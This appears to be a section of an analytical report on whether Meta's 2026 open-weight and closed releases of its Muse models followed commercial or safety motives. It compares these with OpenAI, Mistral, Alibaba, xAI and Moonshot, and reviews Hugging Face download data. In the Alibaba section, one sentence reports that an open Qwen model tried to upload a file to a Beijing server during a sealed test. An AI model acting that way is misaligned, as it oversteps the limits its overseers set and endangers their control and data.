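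Commercial and safety motives are hard to tell apart, because a developer's strongest model is usually both its most valuable and its most dangerous. Either motive would lead Meta to keep its strongest model closed and delay the release of weaker ones. The clearest evidence would come from a model that sells well but adds little danger, which Meta would keep closed to make money but could release openly if it cared only about safety. A licence that limits resale would also suggest a commercial motive, since it does nothing to stop an attacker.

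### Muse Glimmer and the August pledge

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, the same date as Zuckerberg's essay in favour of spreading AI widely. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from Muse Spark. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with 810 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The licence was Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep its legal notices. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology. She called the terms "markedly different from Llama" because they contained no commercial restrictions, though she noted that Meta had released only the weights and not the training data or code. Meta's first open language model since the retreat therefore had freer terms than any of its flagship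 Llama models.

Glimmer's release fits both the commercial and the safety explanations. A model that small probably adds little danger and would have earned Meta little. The Apache licence lets any host sell access without paying Meta, so the company evidently didn't expect to lose much by releasing the model.

More surprisingly, Wang said at the same time that Meta was preparing to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Meta had begun offering that model, as a closed one, only five days earlier. If Meta had published the weights before it launched version 1.3 in September, people could again have downloaded its best model. This suggests that in August Meta had not ruled out an open flagship, unless it already knew that 1.3 would come out before the weights did.

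Outsiders gave commercial reasons for the change. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* argues that Meta "has read the room", because running AI had become much more expensive and businesses wanted control over the models they used. The article that Saini introduces describes Glimmer as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Neither quotes Meta giving these reasons.

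### Muse Spark Open

Meta kept Wang's promise on 15 October, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model is a mixture of experts with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. It can take in a million tokens at once and handles images and audio as well as text.

*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on PyTorch, software for training neural networks, confirms that the released model was version 1.2 with more safety training. The added training was meant to make the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", the problem Meta raises about open releases in its safety framework.

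Lambert thinks the model is much more likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2, as PyTorch says it is, than a version of 1.3 that Meta damaged in this extra training. He says many observers believed the latter because the model came out after 1.3 and was less capable. If it is a version of 1.2, the safety training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point. With so small a drop, Meta's desire to keep its model competitive would not have stopped it from doing the same earlier.

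It is less clear how much the training protects anyone. The model's documentation, which Lambert quotes, recommends that users add their own guardrails. A bank building a customer service tool will probably follow this advice, but someone writing malware won't. On the day of the release, Meta also added the model to TorchTitan, its software for large-scale training, so that developers could tune the model for their own purposes. Others can use the same software to try to undo the safety training.

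According to PyTorch, the release also gave rivals a model with the same base as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta was still selling. This means that Meta started both models from the same pre-trained network and trained them further in different ways. Meta also disclosed Muse Spark Open's parameter count, and anyone could work out its design from the files. It had kept the parameter count and design of version 1.1 secret. If Meta had closed its models mainly to stop rivals from copying their design, it was evidently less worried about that by October, at least for this model.

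Muse Spark Open also makes it harder to believe that size was a serious obstacle. On the July 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg had said that some models were becoming too large to be practical for others. Muse Spark Open has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta advertises it as a model people can run at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes.

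The mixture-of-experts design makes this fast enough to be useful. For each token, the computer has to read only the 42 billion active parameters, which take up about 42 gigabytes. At the 1.2 terabytes per second that Meta quotes for the chip's memory, this takes about 0.035 seconds, so the computer can generate at most 29 tokens per second. With a dense model of the same total size, it would generate fewer than two. Behemoth would still have been far too big for this setup, but businesses could have rented larger machines.

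### The Muse Model License

Muse Spark Open came with its own licence, which is much stricter than Glimmer's. Meta describes its "limited commercial terms" as allowing many developers to use the model for free. Lambert lists four restrictions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Companies above a revenue limit need a separate licence from Meta.
- Users must accept Meta's policy on what they may do with the model.
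- These terms also cover the model's outputs and any models that people derive from it.

The licence allows companies to use the model for internal research and applications. Financial Express reports that developers may also distil smaller models from it, although Lambert thinks the terms leave some legal doubt about using the model's outputs as training data.

Accounts of the revenue limit differ. Financial Express reports that it is $20 million over the previous 12 months, including affiliates' revenue, and applies to businesses that sell access to the model or its outputs. Lambert says it is $20 million a month across a company's entire business. A host that earns $120 million a year, or $10 million a month, would need a separate agreement according to Financial Express but not according to Lambert.

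Both versions are far stricter for cloud companies than the Llama 2 licence, whose limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large companies. The new terms can affect a fairly ordinary company that rents out computing and has no social network.

Lambert explains that other developers of open-weight models use similar limits to get a share of the revenue when hosts resell their models. One is Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, whose licence Willison (2026) found in July also required a separate agreement for some commercial use. Seven hosts on OpenRouter were already offering K3, and most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts of Muse Spark Open likewise match Meta's price for its closed model. The K3 example makes it more likely that such licences keep hosts' prices up, though neither case shows what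 the agreements contain.

So the licence fits the commercial explanation well. It also contains rules against misuse, but an attacker can ignore them, and Lambert expects many businesses to ignore the licence too, with Meta pursuing only the worst violations. He thinks such complicated terms are an unnecessary risk for a developer that wants people to adopt its model. Meta accepted that risk to gain some control over who profits from reselling the model, which it would have had no reason to do if it were worried only about safety.

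### Muse Wonder

Meta had launched a much stronger model three days before it released Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, announces Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, the company's "most capable models" so far. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's API. Only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, can use Muse Wonder Full.

Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. At these prices, the large programming job that costs $9.25 with Muse Spark would cost $36. In July, Meta had presented itself as the cheap alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. It now charged as much as Anthropic for its best model on general sale, so it probably had more to lose from hosts who could undercut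 it. Meta's own costs are still unknown, and a stronger model usually costs more to run.

Meta says that both Wonder models build on larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3 does. Muse Spark 1.3 shares its base with Muse Spark Open, so the Wonder models presumably have more than 816 billion parameters. Zuckerberg's argument about impractical size might therefore apply to them, but cloud companies that already run Muse Spark Open could probably run a larger model.

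Meta did not release the weights of either Wonder model. On 21 October, Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang had cited security and performance. If Wang was explaining why Muse Wonder is closed, security fits the safety explanation. "Performance" could mean several things, including that the model was too good to give to competitors. In November, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), Muse Wonder was also available through Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. This gives Meta more places to sell the model, but customers still can't download it.

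Meta's general announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), does not mention weights. It says Meta trained the models to refuse harmful requests and protect private information, but still to help programmers find flaws in their own code. Meta promises a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". Until it publishes a rating of Muse Wonder before safeguards were applied, outsiders can't tell whether the company's rules would have blocked an open release.

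### What Meta kept back in October

Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full a score of 56 on its index at launch, according to the Free Press Journal. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored 56, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, and the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 52. The original Muse Spark also scored 52 in April, but the scale has evidently changed, since much stronger models now get the scores that older ones got then.

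Muse Spark Open was well behind. In the same week Lambert gave Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, a score of 38 and described Meta's open model as smarter. Its score must therefore have been above 38, as much as 17 points behind Muse Wonder Full. He placed Meta's model near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, above GLM 5.2 and below GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, all Chinese open-weight models. By comparison, Opus 5.5, at the top of the index, was only 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

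Some of Meta's own figures suggest that the real difference is larger than the index shows. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on the kinds of task it had trained them for and on kinds it hadn't. It found that, at the same level on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar ones than the results for 1.3 would suggest, and it credits this to the larger base model. That would matter to a business with unusual work, but nobody outside Meta appears to have repeated the comparison.

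Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, and Lambert agrees that it is, "by quite some margin". The evidence for Meta's claim that the Wonder models are state of the art is mixed. The Free Press Journal reports that in Meta's own benchmark chart, Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5 on a test of long software projects, ahead of Opus 5.5 (46.3) and GPT-6 Astra (42.5). Both rivals beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and Opus 5.5 did better on health questions.

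These results are strong evidence against the idea that Meta was still withholding its flagship out of embarrassment over Llama 4. By October it had caught up with nearly everyone, yet it kept its best model closed and openly released one that was clearly behind its Chinese rivals. Lambert found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones with similar performance for their size, so Meta could expect people to use its model even though better ones were available.

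### The 71 days

Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August and published its weights on 15 October, 71 days later. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on the day it launched the model.

The delay is consistent with the safety explanation, since Meta had to do the extra training and then test the result. Selling the model first also let the company see how people tried to misuse it while it could still respond. If Meta had found a serious problem in September, it could have cancelled the open release.

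Meta also benefited commercially from the delay. During it, developers could get Muse Spark 1.2 only through Meta, either at full price or, in exchange for their data, at a much lower "contributor" price. Vercel, which offers developers access to many AI models, says the weights were the same at both prices. Once people could download the model, they could use it cheaply without giving Meta their data.

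The order of events slightly favours the commercial reading. Meta had replaced 1.2 with 1.3 in September, but the two are closely related, and a business could have used a free copy of 1.2 for much of the work it was paying to do with 1.3. Muse Wonder gave Meta something to sell that the open model couldn't replace, and Meta released the weights of 1.2 three days later. The timing could be a coincidence. Meta hasn't said when it finished the safety work, but if the open version was ready in early September, the company was probably waiting for Muse Wonder.

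### Muse Ember

Muse Ember, which Meta launched on 9 November, is the best test of whether Meta chooses which models to keep closed on commercial or safety grounds. Meta calls it "our smallest and most efficient model" and designed it for work that AI agents repeat many times a day, such as reading long documents or completing small parts of a programming job. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists API prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), a software directory entry, notes that Meta's page states no open weights and that Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary.

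Muse Ember scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and according to TrustList, Meta gave 37 as the score for Muse Spark 1.3. These scores may not be comparable with October's, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests. On this measure, Muse Ember is about as capable as a close relative of the model whose weights Meta had published 25 days before. It could still be better at biology or hacking, which a general index doesn't measure separately. But if Meta had considered only safety, Muse Ember would have been a good candidate for an open release.

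Muse Ember is more valuable commercially than its size suggests. Meta estimates that it costs $0.14 per task on the index, compared with $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3, according to Mint. Businesses that run thousands of agents would want it for routine work and would pay for Muse Wonder to do the planning. Muse Ember is also the first model that Meta trained with Muse Wonder Full, which developers can't reach through the API. Releasing its weights would therefore let competitors benefit somewhat, if indirectly, from Meta's most protected model.

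However, the low price fits poorly with the commercial explanation. If $0.10 and $0.50 barely cover Meta's costs, other hosts couldn't charge much less, and Meta would lose little by releasing the weights. But the company may value the customers more than the profit on each task, since a business that uses Muse Ember through Meta's API can easily add Muse Wonder.

Muse Ember is also too recent to show much about Meta's reasons. If Meta again waited 71 days to release the weights, it would release Muse Wonder's on 22 December 2026 and Muse Ember's on 19 January 2027.

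### How well the explanations fit

| Model | First offered closed | Weights released | Meta's best model at the time of the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Never | 23 July 2024 | The same model |
| Muse Glimmer | Never | 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026, as Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder Full |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Not as of November 2026 | |
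| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Not as of November 2026 | |

Meta now uses the tiered release that Axios reported in April, but the tiers don't depend on size, since people can download an 816-billion-parameter model but not the smallest one. Meta opened models that were either small or already out of date as products, and kept closed those that were newest and most useful to sell.

Meta's later releases fit badly with a policy of openness by default, under which Meta would need a particular reason to withhold each new model. Wang may have given such a reason for Muse Wonder, but Meta doesn't seem to have given one for Muse Ember.

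The failure of Llama 4 is an even weaker explanation for the retreat, because Meta kept its best model closed after recovering from it. The failure may still explain why Meta started over in 2025 and had no flagship model to release for a year.

Only the safety explanation accounts for the extra training Meta gave Muse Spark Open, which took time and slightly reduced the model's performance. It is harder to reconcile with the revenue limit and with Muse Ember. It must also account for why Meta could openly release a descendant of a model that, by Wang's account, had raised alarms about biology. The extra training is an answer only if its effects survive hostile fine-tuning.

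Commercial interest fits the most details, including the licence, the timing and the choice of models. This doesn't imply that Meta was indifferent to safety, since it may have decided which models to open, and when, mainly for commercial reasons and then done the safety work that an open release required.

Commercial and safety motives would both lead Meta to keep Muse Wonder's weights private until it replaces the model. If Meta publishes the weights soon after the successor goes on sale, profit was probably its main reason for withholding them. Safety would be a better explanation if Meta still withholds them once Muse Wonder earns little and people can download equally capable models from other developers.

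## Other developers that closed their weights near the frontier

When Meta launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights in April 2026, the news site AlgeriaTech described the move as part of "a pattern seen across the industry". OpenAI had started open and later closed, and Mistral had started as Europe's open-source champion before moving towards selling access to businesses. If AI developers generally stop publishing weights as they approach the frontier, Meta would probably have closed its flagship anyway, and Llama 4's failure and Meta's new staff matter less as explanations.

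Developers have not followed this pattern consistently since. Mistral released the weights of its largest model six months later. Alibaba released the weights of its flagship in August 2026 but withheld those of the next one in November.

### OpenAI

OpenAI set the best-known precedent for withholding a language model as too dangerous. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a made-up news story fairly convincingly. OpenAI published only the smallest version, about a twelfth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages while researchers looked for misuse, and in November it published the full weights and reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

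OpenAI was still a non-profit when it announced GPT-2 and had no product that a release could have undercut. It created a for-profit arm the following month and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July, but still released the model.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid interface instead of releasing the weights. It explained in its announcement that selling access would help pay for research, that few organisations besides big companies could run such large models, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. Zuckerberg gave similar reasons on Meta's earnings call in July 2025, except that he talked about not helping competitors rather than wanting revenue. The argument about size is weaker now, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, less than half as many as the Llama model that Meta published four years later.

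OpenAI also stopped describing how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for leaving out the model's size, design, hardware and training data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected that to change. OpenAI was by then selling ChatGPT subscriptions and developer access to its models.

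OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes as text-only reasoning models. By releasing these openly while keeping its flagship closed, OpenAI adopted a tiered release about a year before Meta did.

### Mistral

Three French researchers, two of them formerly at Meta's AI research organisation, founded Mistral in April 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Anyone could download the company's first models. In February 2024 it launched a stronger one, Mistral Large, only through paid services, including Microsoft's cloud, but didn't claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that sales would pay for research and that Mistral would keep an open range alongside the commercial one.

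For the next year and a half, Mistral mixed the two approaches. In July 2024 it let people download Large 2 but required a paid licence for commercial use, and in May 2025 it released Medium 3 without its weights. In December 2025 it released Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*.

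Mistral has since gone further in that direction. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, it previewed the trillion-parameter Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights for 27 October. The weights were out by 29 October, when she covered the release in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

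Mistral spent the three weeks in between improving the model. In its announcement, Mistral reports that extra training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, and that the model now refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, up from about 95% in the preview. So people could download a better model than the one Mistral had been selling, whereas Meta's extra safety training seems to have made Muse Spark Open slightly worse.

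Mistral now says it is committed to building the world's most capable models "and releasing them openly". It has a commercial reason to do so, because it sells hosting, customisation and help with running its models on customers' own machines, under the slogan of "sovereign AI". A European ministry that worries about an American company cutting it off is paying Mistral partly so that it can keep a copy of the weights.

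### Alibaba

For a long time Alibaba released its smaller Qwen models and kept the largest, called Max, for its own services. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top-tier models closed since late 2025, including those of Qwen3.7-Max.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and Fortune (2026) reports that it attracted more attention than any model since DeepSeek's R1. On 3 August Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights the following week, which it did. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls it the first Max model anyone could download and presents the release as Alibaba's answer to Kimi K3. But Alibaba reserved image input for its cloud customers, and the downloadable version could handle only text.

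Alibaba launched the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November and kept its weights closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but the contrast holds only for the previous one. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba will release smaller versions soon, a return to its earlier policy.

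Alibaba doesn't seem to have explained why it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. Size can't be the reason, since the model has the same 2.4 trillion parameters as the one whose weights Alibaba had released 15 weeks earlier.

Safety is a more plausible reason, because concern about open-weight models had grown that autumn. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed test. Alibaba responded by removing data that would make Qwen4-Max better at attacking computer systems and adding training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Alibaba also said its internal tests found no evidence that the model significantly helped users with dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. If Alibaba believes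 those tests, it had less reason to withhold this model on safety grounds than most developers do.

Alibaba had clear commercial reasons to keep the weights closed. It sells computing as well as models, and it aims to build 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, so outside hosts would have competed with both businesses. Alibaba also says the average cost of a task on its internal test fell from $4.43 with the last model to $1.67 with the new one. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* describes the arrangement as a way for Alibaba to keep its flagship to itself while maintaining its open-source platform, an interpretation that fits the facts well.

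### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has been slow to release its models openly. It published the untuned base version of Grok-1 in March 2024, according to Geek News Central's *Elon Musk Says xAI Has Open Sourced Grok 2.5* (2025), a few weeks after Musk sued OpenAI partly over its abandonment of openness. In February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3 for subscribers to X's most expensive tier, Musk said that Grok 2 would soon be open, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*. xAI released it in August.

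Musk described the model he released as xAI's best of the previous year. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects but bars using the model to train other large models. By then the weights were much less useful to a competitor. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* names four Chinese model families that already led among downloadable models.

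Musk also promised to release Grok 3's weights in about six months. TechBriefly (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan in February 2026, a year after the model's launch, and describes a pattern in which xAI opens each generation once its successor is stable. xAI is effectively deciding by a model's age, which mostly reflects whether anyone would still pay for it, rather than by how dangerous it is.

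Meta's releases now look more like xAI's than OpenAI's or Mistral's, because Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 after replacing it. But Meta took 71 days, and its open model was close to the best available for download.

### Developers that kept releasing their best weights

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its paid service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls it the company's flagship. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and in Moonshot's own tests it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

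Moonshot did worry about misuse. Constantin (2026) explains in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company reduced the hacking data used in training before it released the weights. Metro Libre reports that the released model solves 81% of one set of hard cybersecurity problems, and that the unrestricted one would have solved 90.5%. The released model therefore fails roughly twice as many problems, but it still solves most of the set, and someone with the weights could train it on the missing material.

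DeepSeek releases its models on looser terms. It released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to the model without permission. Flash is the smallest model in a new family, but DeepSeek (2026) said in September that outside tests put it ahead of the older V4-Pro, which it was phasing out. DeepSeek's best model was therefore an open one. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that the October revision scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and that other hosts have undercut DeepSeek's own prices in the past. DeepSeek is also preparing a larger model, V4.1-Pro, but it is not yet clear whether the terms will be as loose.

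Mistral's charts of open-weight models include Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, both of which compete with Large 4. Z.ai, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to have closed the weights of a flagship model by mid-November 2026. Xiaomi's position is the most similar to Meta's in 2024, because it makes its money from phones, cars and appliances and loses little if another company hosts its model.

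### The decisions side by side

| Model | First offered | What happened to the weights | Reason the developer gave | What it was selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Released in stages by November 2019 | Misuse | Nothing |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Withheld | Revenue, size and misuse | Access to the model |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Withheld, along with most technical details | Competition and safety (for the missing details) | Access and ChatGPT subscriptions |
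| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Withheld | Revenue to pay for research | Access, including through Microsoft |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Released about three weeks later | Customers should control their own AI | Access, hosting and customisation |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Text-only version released within about a week | None reported | Cloud computing and access |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Withheld | None reported | Cloud computing and access |
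| Grok 2 | 2024 | Released in August 2025 | A newer model had replaced it | Subscriptions to X |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Released 12 days later | To advance open AI | Access |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | Released | To open-source frontier models | Access |

### Does closing follow capability?

This claim could mean that developers withhold a model once it can do something dangerous, but if so, they have very different ideas of danger. OpenAI at first withheld a model that wrote passable fake news, while Moonshot published one that solves most of a set of hard cybersecurity problems. All the open flagships of autumn 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 was. If companies stop releasing weights at some level of ability, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral have all passed the level where OpenAI stopped.

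Stan cites charts that Alibaba published at the launch of Qwen4-Max, which show the same thing within a single month. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the closed Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, while Kimi K3.1, which anyone could already download, scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max did better on another coding test, where it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5, so it may well be stronger at some things, but it isn't clearly far ahead of other models.

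The claim fits better if it is about rank, with developers closing their models when they are ahead and opening them when they are behind. The leaders on the Artificial Analysis index are closed. Mistral also fits. It kept Large closed in 2024, when it presented the model as second only to GPT-4 among those available through a paid interface, and it opened Large 4, which Lambert put 20 points behind the leader in October. Alibaba opened its flagship when Moonshot was getting the attention.

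Meta, however, doesn't fit the claim that developers close their models when they are ahead. Epoch AI ranked Llama 3.1 405B third when Meta released its weights, and another index ranked Muse Spark fourth when Meta withheld its weights. Moonshot doesn't fit either, if its own test results are right. A company that closes its models because it is ahead is presumably protecting its lead from competitors, which is a commercial motive. So even where the claim holds, it isn't evidence that the company acted for safety reasons.

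### Does it follow having something to sell?

OpenAI and Mistral both cited the need for revenue as a reason for withholding weights. OpenAI, which had released GPT-2's weights before it had a product to sell, withheld GPT-3's once it had one. Mistral withheld the weights of its best model on the day it announced its deal with Microsoft.

But by autumn 2026 every developer in the table was selling something, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral, which charged for access to flagships whose weights they released. Selling access clearly doesn't force a company to close its model. The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro*, citing Bloomberg's sources, says that investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion in October and that the company hopes to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

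An open model can cost more to use than a closed one. The programming job that costs $9.25 with Meta's closed Muse Spark costs $10.50 with Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max and $18 with Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's licence, like Meta's, requires a separate agreement with large resellers. Moonshot sets the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue.

A more careful version of the claim would depend on what customers are paying for. A bank that buys from Mistral may want a model that nobody can take away from it, and an American firm that wouldn't send its data to Beijing may still be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers. Open weights make the product more attractive to those customers, but a subscriber to X or somebody using Meta's agent on their phone has no use for them. On this version, publishing weights helps Mistral and Moonshot win business, while xAI and Meta would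 mainly be helping their competitors by publishing theirs.

That explanation seems to fit best, but someone could use it to explain almost any release by deciding afterwards what each company's customers want. Alibaba, for example, was selling to much the same customers in August, when it opened its flagship, as in November, when it didn't.

### How far these cases can separate the two

Ten decisions by six companies are a small sample, and the decisions weren't independent. In August, Alibaba was reacting to Moonshot. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all announced limits on their models' hacking skills within about four weeks. If one of them had acted differently, the others might have too.

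Capability and sales also tend to rise together, because a company that can afford to train a strong model usually needs customers to pay for it. Comparing a company with its own past helps a little, because culture and ownership vary less within a company over time than between companies. Mistral had a much stronger model and more products to sell in 2026 than in 2024, but it went from closed to open, which counts against the simple form of both claims. Alibaba went from open to closed with a model that was better and cheaper to run, as either claim would predict.

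The precedents are more informative about permanent closure than about delay. GPT-2 is the only model in the table that a developer withheld purely on safety grounds, and OpenAI published it within nine months. When OpenAI and Mistral kept models closed for good, they cited revenue or competition, sometimes alongside safety. If Meta closed Muse Spark permanently and only because of the biological warnings that Wang described, it did something none of these companies had done. This makes it less likely that safety was Meta's only reason, but no less likely that it was one of several.

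The open releases also show that Meta could have sold access to Muse Spark for a few weeks and then published it, much as it did with version 1.2 that autumn. Its framework would have required more tests first, but Meta could have run them if it had badly wanted an open flagship.

Chinese developers were releasing open models, but that doesn't show that an open release would have been safe. Kiến Thức cites an October report by SemiAnalysis, which found that China's leading AI developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31. Mistral, a competitor, found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only 51% of harmful hacking requests. Some Chinese developers may have tested their models thoroughly and kept the results private, but others may have released the weights without finding out what people could do with them.

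## What the retreat did to the norm of open release

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral were all publishing the weights of their best models in autumn 2026, so Meta didn't end open release by withholding Muse Spark's weights. The decision may still have changed what people expect of AI developers and how much a company suffers for keeping its best model closed. Those effects are hard to isolate because Llama was losing ground to Chinese models well before Meta closed any model.

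### What a norm would consist of

Default openness was a norm only if developers felt some pressure to keep releasing their models after it stopped suiting them. That pressure would have come from people who expected open releases and thought badly of developers that stopped. Without it, default openness was a habit that would end when it no longer suited developers.

The pressure could come from programmers who build on one model and count on being able to download the next, or from governments and funders that support open models with money, computing power or favorable rules. A company that closed its models would also have to lose goodwill, recruits or customers as a result.

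Llama's users expected a downloadable successor. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had kept their best models closed for years and grown very quickly, so any penalty for doing so had been small.

### How developers reacted

*Life After Llama*, a newsletter article from the time of the launch, reports that the closed Muse Spark worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama, and calls Meta's change of direction "a significant loss for the developer community". Addy Osmani, a software engineer, wrote in July 2026 that many people felt the change as a loss because Meta had made open weights mainstream. He said he understood the decision and hoped Meta would revisit it, and he credited the company for competing on price.

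Both articles express more disappointment than outrage, though two articles can't show how common these feelings were. One reason may be that nobody lost the Llama models they already had, and people still use them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 152 million downloads of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by May 2026, more than for any other model of about that size that it lists. Developers who wanted a newer model could immediately download a Chinese one.

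### Use of open-weight models before and after Llama 4

Most evidence about who uses open-weight models comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. In their main comparison, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

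Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. Most of the rest went to models from individuals and online communities. These figures cover image generators and other kinds of model as well as language models.

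Other counts put China much further ahead. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had received 41% of the past year's downloads. A table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9% for 2025. The counts probably differ partly because studies credit adapted models differently. If a hobbyist in Ohio fine-tunes Qwen, a researcher can credit downloads of the result to the hobbyist or to Alibaba.

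Lambert and Brand tracked only language models, about 1,500 of them, from November 2023 to March 2026. By the end, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads. Over the next six months, people still downloaded Llama about 152 million times, or roughly 25 million times a month, but they downloaded Qwen about 617 million times, around four times as often.

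These totals are weak evidence about flagships, because about three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A bank that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download to the total, while a program that fetches a tiny model for every test may add thousands. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes only from the data up to July 2025, which may exaggerate the growth after that.

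They also counted derived models, which are fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions that people upload. These are probably a better sign of commitment than downloads, because adapting a model takes at least some work. Meta's share of new derived models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, when Qwen had 69%. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models were derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama.

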